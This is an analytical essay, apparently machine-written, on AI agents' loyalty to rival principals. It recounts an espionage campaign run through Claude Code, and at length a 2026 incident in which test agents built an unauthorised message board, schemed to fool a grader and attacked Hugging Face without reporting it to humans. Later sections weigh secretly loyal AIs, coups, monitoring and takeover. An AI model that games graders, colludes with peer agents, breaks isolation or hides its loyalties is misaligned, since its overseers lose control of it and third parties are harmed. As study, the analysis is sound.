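### Espionage for a human operator

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

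The operators chose the targets, approved each shift from exploring a network to attacking it, and decided which data to keep. Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Several Claude agents worked together because the operators' software divided the campaign into small tasks that each looked harmless alone.

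By the reconciliation test, the agents inherited this conflict from their operators. A person gave them each target, so the intrusions would have stopped if the operators had settled their differences with the targets or lost interest in them. Anthropic doesn't mention any AI agents defending the targets, so the campaign shows agents on only one side of an inherited conflict.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting stolen passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its claims, which slowed them down. Anthropic attributes the false claims to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as fact. The operators suffered agency loss, but there was no sign that Claude was sabotaging them to pursue a competing goal.

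### When user and developer disagree

Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful behaviour, so the hackers lied to it, claiming that they worked for legitimate security firms and that Claude was helping to test defences. Claude's principal could therefore be the hackers who gave the orders, the developer that had forbidden such attacks, or the imaginary security firms that Claude was supposedly helping.

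If the principal is whoever an agent acts for, the hackers were Claude's principal, because they set the goals and received the stolen data. Claude served them fairly loyally while breaking its developer's rules. But the hackers needed a cover story, which suggests that Claude would have been less willing to help if it had known the truth. Its rule-breaking therefore looks more like gullibility than disloyalty to its developer.

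One way to handle the disagreement is to treat the user as the principal for a particular task and the developer as the source of limits on every task. An agent that respects this arrangement is loyal to its user only within those limits. Better checks on users may solve the problem if the agent breaks the limits because someone has deceived it, but they won't if it breaks them knowingly.

The hackers, a Chinese state group, also relied on agents that an American company could withdraw. Anthropic, the developer, spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. No developer could have cut off the group's access if it had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

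Anthropic's investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign's data, so copies of Claude worked for both the attackers and the people who stopped them. Anthropic reports no sign that the investigators' copies protected the attackers' copies. This is only weak evidence that copies stay loyal to opposed principals, because the investigators' copies were analysing records and had no obvious way to bargain with the attackers' copies.

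### A message board between isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym. Each agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents with some of its usual safeguards switched off and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Within days, many of them had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

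OpenAI gave access to two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents ran on at least two models, with roughly 95% on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

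An agent with an impossible task started the message board. The weakness it was supposed to use could not reveal the flag, so the agent left a request for help in a system that all the agents used to install software. Other agents found the request and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. According to OpenAI's own technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

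The agents had separate tasks, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym, and they expected an automated grader to inspect their records and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. A general method of fooling the grader would help them all, and one agent could pass without preventing another from passing. The tonnage-buying agents, by contrast, were competing for wire that only one of them could have.

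So even an agent that cared only about its own grade had a reason to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues believe that OpenAI had never set up the check the agents feared, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

One agent, whose large budget let it keep working for a long time, soon began to organise the others. It took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, and while it was active it issued about a tenth of all assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. The agents also developed rules for objecting to one another's plans, with mixed success. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object before it went ahead.

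This project led the agents to attack Hugging Face in search of records that would explain how the grader worked. After one of them found a way in on 11 July, hundreds abandoned other work to join. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this phase took part.

### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some agents not only shared work but also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. One agent agreed to try to force a restart of its own working environment, which might have taught the others something useful. It never reported back, and its record ends just after the experiment. The others posted warnings not to repeat it.

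Many volunteers thought they had little to lose. Agents that had already seen a calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the grader to notice and fail them. Recruiters looked for agents that were poisoned or had nearly used up their budgets. One agent promised to run an experiment and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that it was poisoned anyway and that the result would save hundreds of others, and the first agent apparently went ahead.

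Such a sacrifice can require little concern for others, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a poisoned agent has a 2% chance of passing. It could try an experiment that would end its run but has a 10% chance of revealing a method that would let 300 other agents pass. On average, the agent would give up 0.02 passes and the others would gain 30. A purely selfish agent would refuse, but one that valued each of the others' passes at a thousandth of its own would accept. If the agent had a 50% chance of passing, it would accept only if it valued each of the others' passes at more than a sixtieth of its own.

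Some of the agents' choices fit this reasoning. The agent that first suggested leaving behind a device to report on the grader removed its own device minutes before submitting its work, because it had decided that the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn. Another agent agreed to end its run with a very large budget remaining, but only after others urged it to, and it judged that its own prospects were already close to zero. These cases, like the experiments on peer preservation, don't show whether agents would accept a heavy loss for one another.

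The volunteers may also have been following orders. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents through an official tool. It later found that some agents had learned during training to communicate through improvised channels when the tool was switched off, and that training had reinforced this behavior. An agent trained to accept work from teammates may treat any message on a shared board as an assignment. One volunteer wrote that "we should obey collective". Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this explanation, which was outside the agreed scope of their work.

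The explanation matters for rival firms because an agent that cares about its peers might knowingly help a competitor's agent. If the agent is instead obeying its teammates, it would help a competitor's agent only after mistaking it for a teammate, and a firm could guard against that by making its agents verify who is giving them orders.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

To study why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have more than one reason.

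| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Information about the grader, or access to it** | 97 |
| **Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts** | 89 |
| **Shared infrastructure or passwords and keys** | 66 |
| **Exploring in case something useful turned up** | 44 |
| **An assignment from another agent** | 25 |
| **Resetting the program the agent had to attack** | 25 |
| **Helping peers or returning a favour** | 21 |

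About 60% of the agents joined the attack mainly because of the grader, and about 30% mainly for solutions or records. OpenAI's report emphasizes the search for solutions more, but both accounts trace the attack to the agents' attempts to pass the test. Few agents seem to have joined mainly out of solidarity, although many freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks.

The agents pursued only a passing grade, but they did so against their principal's wishes. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and many acknowledged in writing that Hugging Face was out of bounds. They damaged the interests of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a third party, and so fit the definition of a bloc. This was also a correlated failure, because similar agents went wrong together in similar circumstances.

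Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, expects later groups of agents to have more ambitious goals, because an agent that wants something difficult is more likely to need help. The behavior of the Hugging Face agents only partly supports this prediction. They sought help after getting stuck, but they kept the same modest goal as the group grew.

The evidence about motives has a serious weakness. The investigators had six days to study about 1,300 records, most of them extremely long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do much of the reading. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not notice it lying but could not rule it out, and they had no time to check the classification of motives carefully.

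### The agent that declined

One agent noticed that another was probably using a Hugging Face account to upload malicious files. It wrote that this was malicious activity it should avoid, and it took no part in the attack, but it did not alert anyone at OpenAI or Hugging Face. Across all the records, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did. Some agents wrote that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

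This refusal made no difference because the attack on Hugging Face, unlike the joint seizure in the loyalty model, did not depend on any single agent. An objection did work on another occasion, when an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent objected to manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. But the first agent had chosen to ask, and it could have ignored the answer. In a group this large, a loyal agent can protect its principal much more reliably by reporting what it sees than by refusing or objecting, if the principal has given it a way to report.

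Tens of thousands of agents ran, but only about 1,200 used the board, so the high rate of participation does not mean that nine in ten AI agents would join such an attack. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may have attracted those least inclined to object. The missing safeguards also mattered, since in OpenAI's later tests models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they had the instructions and software that the company uses in its products.

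### The search for a case between rivals

All the agents in the Hugging Face incident had the same principal and similar training, so they had no inherited conflict to overcome. The incident shows that agents can organise themselves against their principal's instructions within days, but not that the agents of rival firms would do the same. In the espionage campaign, the humans had opposed interests, but the agents broadly did what their operators wanted. A case that combined features of both incidents would involve agents of rival principals working together against those principals.

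A limited search of news reports up to September 2026 found no such case. In simulations, models from different developers have agreed on prices, but these agreements could benefit the models' principals. The closest real incidents each seem to involve models from a single developer. Anderson describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate runs.

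collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. They shared answers and ways around restrictions, and the researchers who found the posts believe that these were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Since the wiki was public, another company's agents could have joined in. According to Mint's *OpenAI bots took control of German website, found ways to bypass restrictions*, only about half of the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI. But an agent can call itself anything, so the other names are not evidence that a second company's agents were there.

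The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none has occurred. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in only after it found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which recognised two of the credentials. If the agents of two competing firms conspired, each firm might hold only part of the evidence and have commercial reasons not to share it.

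An experiment by Anthropic, which Anderson also describes, suggests that compatible tasks were important to the cooperation in July. Anthropic told several Claude agents to convert the same codebase into different programming languages, so one agent's success meant another's failure. Although the agents all came from one developer, as the Hugging Face agents did, they tried to shut one another down, and some escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

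Agents of rival firms will often have incompatible tasks but may still face a common obstacle. Suppose an insurer requires the purchasing agents of two motor makers to pass the same automated audit. The agents could share ways to cheat the audit while still bidding against each other for copper. Neither firm would suspect the cheating from watching the auctions, and both could lose their insurance because of it.

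## Whom opposed loyalties protect

People who expect many AIs, controlled by many different people, to keep humanity safe usually have loyal AIs in mind. In an interview with TIME in January 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that AI systems will be subservient because people set their goals. Humans evolved a drive to dominate because they live in hierarchies, he said, and nobody would buy an AI with that drive. If someone builds a dangerous AI anyway, by mistake or on purpose, he expects smarter and better-behaved AIs to stop it, as police and armies stop violent people. "It's my good AI against your bad AI," he said. He wants developers to share AI widely so that well-meaning people stay ahead.

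LeCun also sees wide access as a safeguard against powerful companies. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI a much bigger danger than any other, because a few companies could come to control what everyone reads.

Vitalik Buterin reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the most powerful AI will be obedient. He argues that defence against such an AI is unrealistic only if one actor gets far ahead of the rest. For instance, an attacker who alone has a superhuman tool for finding software flaws will break into many systems, but if everyone has the tool, developers can fix the flaws before they release their programs. Buterin therefore wants AI to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, and he thinks an American race for dominance would make the world less safe. But he would also slow the most advanced AI, preferably through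 a treaty on hardware.

TIME's interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would lose if anyone could run a powerful AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons although the police have a legal monopoly. His comparison has another weakness. A police force is supposed to protect anyone who calls it, but an AI loyal to its owner is more like a bodyguard. If every rich household in a town hires a good bodyguard, those households may be safe from one another while their poorer neighbours are no safer than before.

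Critics of the balance-of-power argument reply that it fails if AIs want something different from people and are willing to coordinate. In that case, the number of AIs and what they control, relative to people, matter much more than how many firms and governments own them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) estimates that by 2030 companies could afford to run millions or billions of AI workers if the systems were as efficient as the human brain. A few early acts of sabotage might not give people enough warning, since populations have often moved quickly from peace to revolt once they saw a chance to win together.

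The reply applies only if disloyalty is widespread. But loyal AIs can also do great harm if their principals want them to, so whether rivalry protects people depends on whether the threat comes from disloyal AIs or from the principals of loyal ones.

### One misaligned AI

Opposed loyalties help most when one AI turns against people and the others remain loyal to their owners. Those owners may agree on nothing else, but they all have a reason to stop an AI that threatens them.

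The loyal AIs must also be capable enough to stop it. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its competitors when its AIs begin to speed up its research tenfold. The company would make two and a half years of ordinary progress in the next three months, and its competitors' systems might no longer be useful for defence. Everyone else might then depend on the leading company's AI for protection against that same AI.

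Wider access narrows this gap but creates more potential attackers. Suppose each of N owners has a probability *a* of launching an attack, either deliberately or because its AI goes wrong, and defenders stop a share *d* of attacks. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is

1 − (1 − a × (1 − d))^N.

With five owners, a 2% chance of attack from each, and defenders who stop half of all attacks, the risk of a successful attack is about 5%. With 500 owners, defenders would have to stop 99.5% of attacks to keep the risk at that level, which means failing a hundred times less often.

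LeCun and Buterin in effect expect wide access to improve defences enough to offset the extra attackers. The argument is most convincing for software, because developers can repair a program before an attacker sees it. Defences against engineered diseases have to reach people and buildings, which takes longer. Nobody has measured how quickly either kind of defence would improve.

Who is protected also depends on the kind of defence people choose. Shutting down the dangerous AI protects everyone, including people who have no AI of their own. Buterin is wary of relying on this because it may require a dominant power that watches the whole world, and a hostile AI could take over the surveillance system. He would rather "armor the sheep" with, for example, air filters and secure software. Such protection is harder to turn against people, but a village that cannot afford the filters gains much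 less from them.

Own-goal conflict might also lead other misaligned AIs to oppose the attacker for a while, as the battle-royale argument predicts.

### Seizing power with loyal AI

An AI can also help a person take over a country by doing exactly as it is told. According to Forethought, even dictators currently need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that all of them cooperate is about 0.6%. Real officers watch what their colleagues do, so their choices are less independent and coups succeed more often than this. But a plotter with 100 AI officers loyal to him alone would not have to persuade any of them.

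Forethought describes three ways in which AI could make coups easier. AI workers could be openly loyal to a leader, they could be secretly loyal to someone, or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that designs weapons, plans strategy and breaks into computers. In one scenario, officials hurriedly buy robot soldiers during an international crisis. The developer trains the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so some of them would carry out illegal orders.

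In such a coup the plotter's agents are loyal, so inherited conflict helps only if other people have loyal agents too. Forethought recommends that militaries buy AI systems from several providers and that nobody command enough of them to stage a coup. A plotter might not need many, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, suggested in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that several branches of government should have access to the best AI systems. A court or legislature could then investigate the executive without relying on the executive's own AI.

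Secret loyalties are harder to guard against because nobody knows which agents belong to the plotter. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Dave Banerjee expects plotters to wait until AIs can train their successors, then order one to pass the loyalty on to each new model. But he thinks secret loyalties should be easier to counter than misalignment. The plotter would probably have to give the order in ordinary language, so a company could monitor what people ask the AIs that do its research to do. Auditors could also test a model for loyalty to particular people. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority suspects, such as company leaders and senior officials, or between 500 and 2,000 people if he includes everyone with access to the training systems.

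He also argues that rival developers can check each other's models. A plotter who has corrupted one company's model has probably not corrupted the others, so a government could give the same work to Claude, Gemini and GPT and investigate any discrepancies. This would work less well against misalignment, which may be correlated across models.

This check would fail if one plotter reached every leading developer, or if one company's models became too advanced for the others to check. Banerjee thinks the second is more likely than not.

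Different plotters might also protect each other without agreeing to. Suppose an executive has corrupted one model and a foreign government has corrupted another. Each model would gain by exposing its rival, but the discovery might lead to an audit of every developer, which would expose its own secret loyalty as well. Both models might therefore stay silent, although their principals are enemies. A third model with no secret loyalty would not have this reason to stay silent.

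Conflict that comes from the agents' own goals is an unreliable defence against a coup. A disloyal agent might ruin the plan, but it might also help the plotter and later remove him. Forethought warns that a coup using misaligned AIs could succeed temporarily, until the AIs took power themselves.

### Two rulers or many citizens

AIs split between two rival rulers protect far fewer people than the same number of AIs loyal to many different citizens. If one ruler plans a levy of 100 on each of ten million people, the rival's AIs have no reason to object and might advise their own ruler to copy it. The two sets of AIs oppose each other only where their rulers disagree, and both rulers would like obedient subjects.

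If every citizen has a loyal agent, ten million agents have a reason to resist the levy. Each citizen has only 100 at stake, too little to justify going to court alone. But the agents could organise cheaply, and if each spent 1 on its citizen's behalf, they would have ten million for a lawsuit or a strike fund.

However, a loyal agent is of limited use to someone who has no power. A personal assistant cannot stop a tank, and if it runs on a company's servers, the company can switch it off. If one developer supplies all ten million assistants, a single secret loyalty could turn them all against their users. Citizens therefore need some control over the computers their agents run on, and institutions that let their agents' objections affect what the government does.

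Loyalty to the law could also protect people who have no agent. An AI general that refused an unlawful order would protect everyone the order would have harmed. One proposal would require companies to train their models to put the law ahead of the company, and to have outsiders verify this. The requirement would be much less useful if a ruler could change the law first. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders should support limits on AI-enabled coups before they know who could stage one.

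### War between principals

When the threat is war between principals, inherited conflict causes the danger. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which developers learn to build very powerful AIs that follow orders. The owners of the first one could use it to stop others from building more, but they may hesitate because the attempt could lead to nuclear war. If they do, more and more people acquire such AIs, and eventually someone orders one to hide, improve itself, build an arsenal and attack. Whoever strikes first probably wins, so waiting becomes dangerous.

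A commenter on the essay objected that if a first strike were so decisive, the first owner could have used one to prevent any rivals from appearing, and if it were too weak for that, later attackers should not expect to win outright either. The author answered that a successful strike could still be difficult and bloody, and that people might put it off until it was even more destructive. The scenario therefore requires an attack strong enough to win but bloody enough that the first owners hold back. Another commenter doubted that attackers have such a large advantage outside biotechnology.

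The number of owners also matters. The essay notes that the world has so far survived with nine nuclear-armed states, and suggests that a handful of governments with superintelligent AIs might also survive for a while. One commenter thought that more participants could strengthen deterrence, because everyone else would unite against an aggressor. This would do little against an AI that had prepared its attack underground, since the others might not identify the attacker in time.

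Loyal agents might also help prevent wars. If war is likely to ruin their principals and a better deal is available, capable agents should say so, unless their principals have told them not to. But models do not necessarily give such advice. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, for example, they never chose any of the eight available concessions.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have proposed *safe Pareto improvements* to reduce the damage to principals when their agents fail to agree. A *Pareto improvement* makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A safe one is a change to the agents' instructions that does this however the agents would have bargained, so the principals do not need to predict who would win.

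In a hypothetical example, two states send agents to negotiate over a strait, and each agent can demand control or yield. If both demand control, the states go to war.

| | Other agent demands | Other agent yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent demands** | −10 | 4 |
| **Agent yields** | 0 | 2 |

*Payoff to the agent's own state*

In one equilibrium, each agent demands control one time in six. If either demanded it more often, the other would do better to yield. Each state gets 1.67 on average in this equilibrium, although the agents cause a war one time in 36.

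Now suppose the states agree to close the strait for a month, instead of fighting, if both agents demand control. Each state would then lose 3. If the agents take this smaller loss into account, the prospect of a clash deters them less, and in the new equilibrium each demands control two times in five. The average payoff falls to 1.2, so replacing war with a milder outcome leaves both states worse off.

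With a safe Pareto improvement, both states also instruct their agents to negotiate as if the closure meant a loss of 10. The agents then make demands as rarely as before, but a clash means a loss of only 3, so the average payoff rises to 1.86. Each state does at least as well under the new instructions, whatever the agents would have done in the original negotiation.

This works only if the agents treat the new negotiation as they would have treated the old one. A state could also cheat by secretly telling its agent the true cost. If the other agent still demanded control only one time in six, the cheating state could demand control every time and get 2.83 on average. Each side must therefore be able to check the other agent's instructions, which brings back the difficulty of proving that a disclosed program is the one running.

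The improvement is also safe only for the two states. An island that imports its food through the strait might suffer more from a month's closure than from a brief war. The states could include the island's losses in their agreement, but the method doesn't require them to.

Disloyal agents would make the outcome of such negotiations harder to predict. They might keep a truce that their states did not want, as the soldiers in the trenches did, or keep fighting after their states had made peace. Either way, the people near the battlefield would have no agent to protect them.

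### A bargain at others' expense

Agents that can settle a dispute peacefully can also settle it in a way that is unfair to people outside it. For example, two states may want to dam a river they share but have argued for years about who should get the water. The delay has protected farmers in a third country downstream, who depend on the river. If the two states' agents agree on a division that is fair to both states, the states build the dam and the farmers lose their water.

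Every agent in this story is loyal and competent. The two states avoid war, and each gets more water than before. Better negotiators leave the farmers worse off, because mistrust between the states had been protecting them. If AI can monitor whether each side keeps its promises, the states may also manage to keep a bargain that would once have broken down.

Conflict from the agents' own goals might wreck the agreement if, for instance, one state's agent tried to take extra water for a data centre the agent wanted to control. But this would not give the farmers any right to the water, and the agent might take even more than the state would have.

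Competition can also harm outsiders even when no one makes a bargain. In one scenario, companies' AI managers loyally serve their boards. The boards give their managers more and more freedom because slower companies lose business, and the companies trade mainly with each other. Their factories eventually use up the farmland, water and clean air that people need.

Critics of this scenario ask why a loyal manager would let it happen. It could warn its board and negotiate limits with the other managers, and keeping people alive should cost very little in such a rich economy. Supporters answer that companies may still fail to agree while each fears falling behind. If so, the problem is bargaining between principals, and making the managers more loyal would not be enough to solve it.

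An agent can harm the person it serves. An AI manager might raise the value of a shareholder's stock by having a factory release poison into the river that supplies her drinking water. The manager is loyal to her as an investor, but no agent in the company acts for her as a resident.

### Misalignment on all sides

If every side's AIs become disloyal, inherited conflict disappears, and rulers and company executives are as exposed as everyone else.

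Conflict from the agents' own goals could still help people by making a joint takeover less attractive. Suppose ten AIs could together seize resources worth 100, with an even chance of success. If they would split the resources equally, the attempt is worth 5 to each on average, and people could win over one of them with a guaranteed 6. A single AI that could seize everything with the same chance of success would want more than 50. But the AI would have to believe the offer, and winning it over would not stop the other nine unless they needed its help.

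A lasting balance between the AIs might leave nothing for people. If ten misaligned AIs divided the world and each filled its territory with a different product, people would be no better off than if one AI had filled all of it with a single product. Competing powers may restrain each other's extremes and produce a more tolerable world, as some people expect, if some of those powers value what people need. It is unclear why this would happen if none of them does.

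The following table compares the five threats.

| Threat | What inherited conflict does | What own-goal conflict does | Who is left unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One misaligned AI** | Does not stop the owners of loyal AIs from uniting against it, and helps if no owner is too far ahead | May lead other misaligned AIs to oppose it for a time | People whom the defences do not reach |
| **Seizure of power with loyal AI** | Helps if citizens and other institutions have loyal agents too | May ruin the coup, or let the AIs take it over | Everyone outside the ruling group |
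| **War between principals** | Causes the war | May interrupt the fighting or prolong it | Civilians and neighbouring countries, and often the principals |
| **Bargain between principals** | Protects outsiders only until the principals settle | May break the bargain without helping its victims | Everyone outside the bargain |
| **Misalignment on all sides** | Disappears | May delay a takeover or let people win over some of the AIs | Everyone, including rulers |

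### People without an agent

People are protected *as principals* when an agent acts on their behalf, whether or not it has a rival, and as a *by-product* of rivalry when a contest between other people's agents protects them. A version of the reconciliation test can distinguish the two. The farmers lost their water when the upstream states made peace, so their protection had been a by-product of the dispute.

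By-products can be valuable, such as the wire buyers' lower prices or the survival of Chinese citizens in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. But the people who benefit usually have no say in how long the protection lasts.

Citizens whose government does not represent them already get some protection from their rulers' need for their work. Suppose a regime gets 60 of every 100 units of revenue from its citizens' labour. A general strike would cost it 60, which gives it a reason to keep workers healthy and reasonably content. If AI took over nine tenths of that work, a strike would cost only 6. Forethought warns that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, and that a ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped him take power.

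A foreign rival's AIs might help these citizens by exposing the regime's crimes or getting news past its censors. The rival would have a reason to help while it wanted to weaken the regime, but it might offer to stop in return for a trade agreement. Domestic institutions with their own AI systems would protect citizens more reliably, provided citizens could hold those institutions to account.

People without access to capable AI may have a government that represents them but no agent of their own. One proposal would require companies to sell any model they use internally. This would prevent a company from keeping its best model to itself, but a farming cooperative that could afford one copy would still be at a disadvantage against a company running ten thousand.

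Buterin proposes giving people AI that runs on their own devices and is explicitly loyal to them. He mentions a Taiwanese app, Message Checker, that scans messages on the user's phone, and imagines more capable versions that would help people resist manipulation by a superintelligent AI. The personal AI could be less capable than the manipulator, because it would only help its user judge what the manipulator said.

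Buterin accepts that this would be hard to provide for everyone within a few years. If time is short, he thinks the politicians, civil servants and programmers whose decisions matter most should come first. Other people would then be protected only as far as those decision-makers served their interests. Buterin also supports public AI initiatives, which would give more people access. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* reports a related proposal, in which outsiders could build tools that work with a dominant company's products without its consent.

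Loyal agents may trade away the interests of future generations, who cannot instruct an agent. Suppose two states share a fishery. Each can gain 10 if they catch all the fish this year, or 3 a year indefinitely if they fish sustainably, which comes to 60 over twenty years. But if the officials in charge expect to leave office in three years and care only about results until then, sustainable fishing is worth only 9 to them, and their loyal agents will agree to empty the fishery.

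Living people could appoint an agent to represent future generations, much as a court appoints a guardian for a child. The agent might veto the fishing agreement or demand, as compensation, a fund that nobody could spend for fifty years. Unlike a child, who can eventually complain about a bad guardian, people born a century from now could not complain until the fish were gone. Someone alive today would have to decide what the agent should protect and check that it did, and that person might also want the fish to be caught now.
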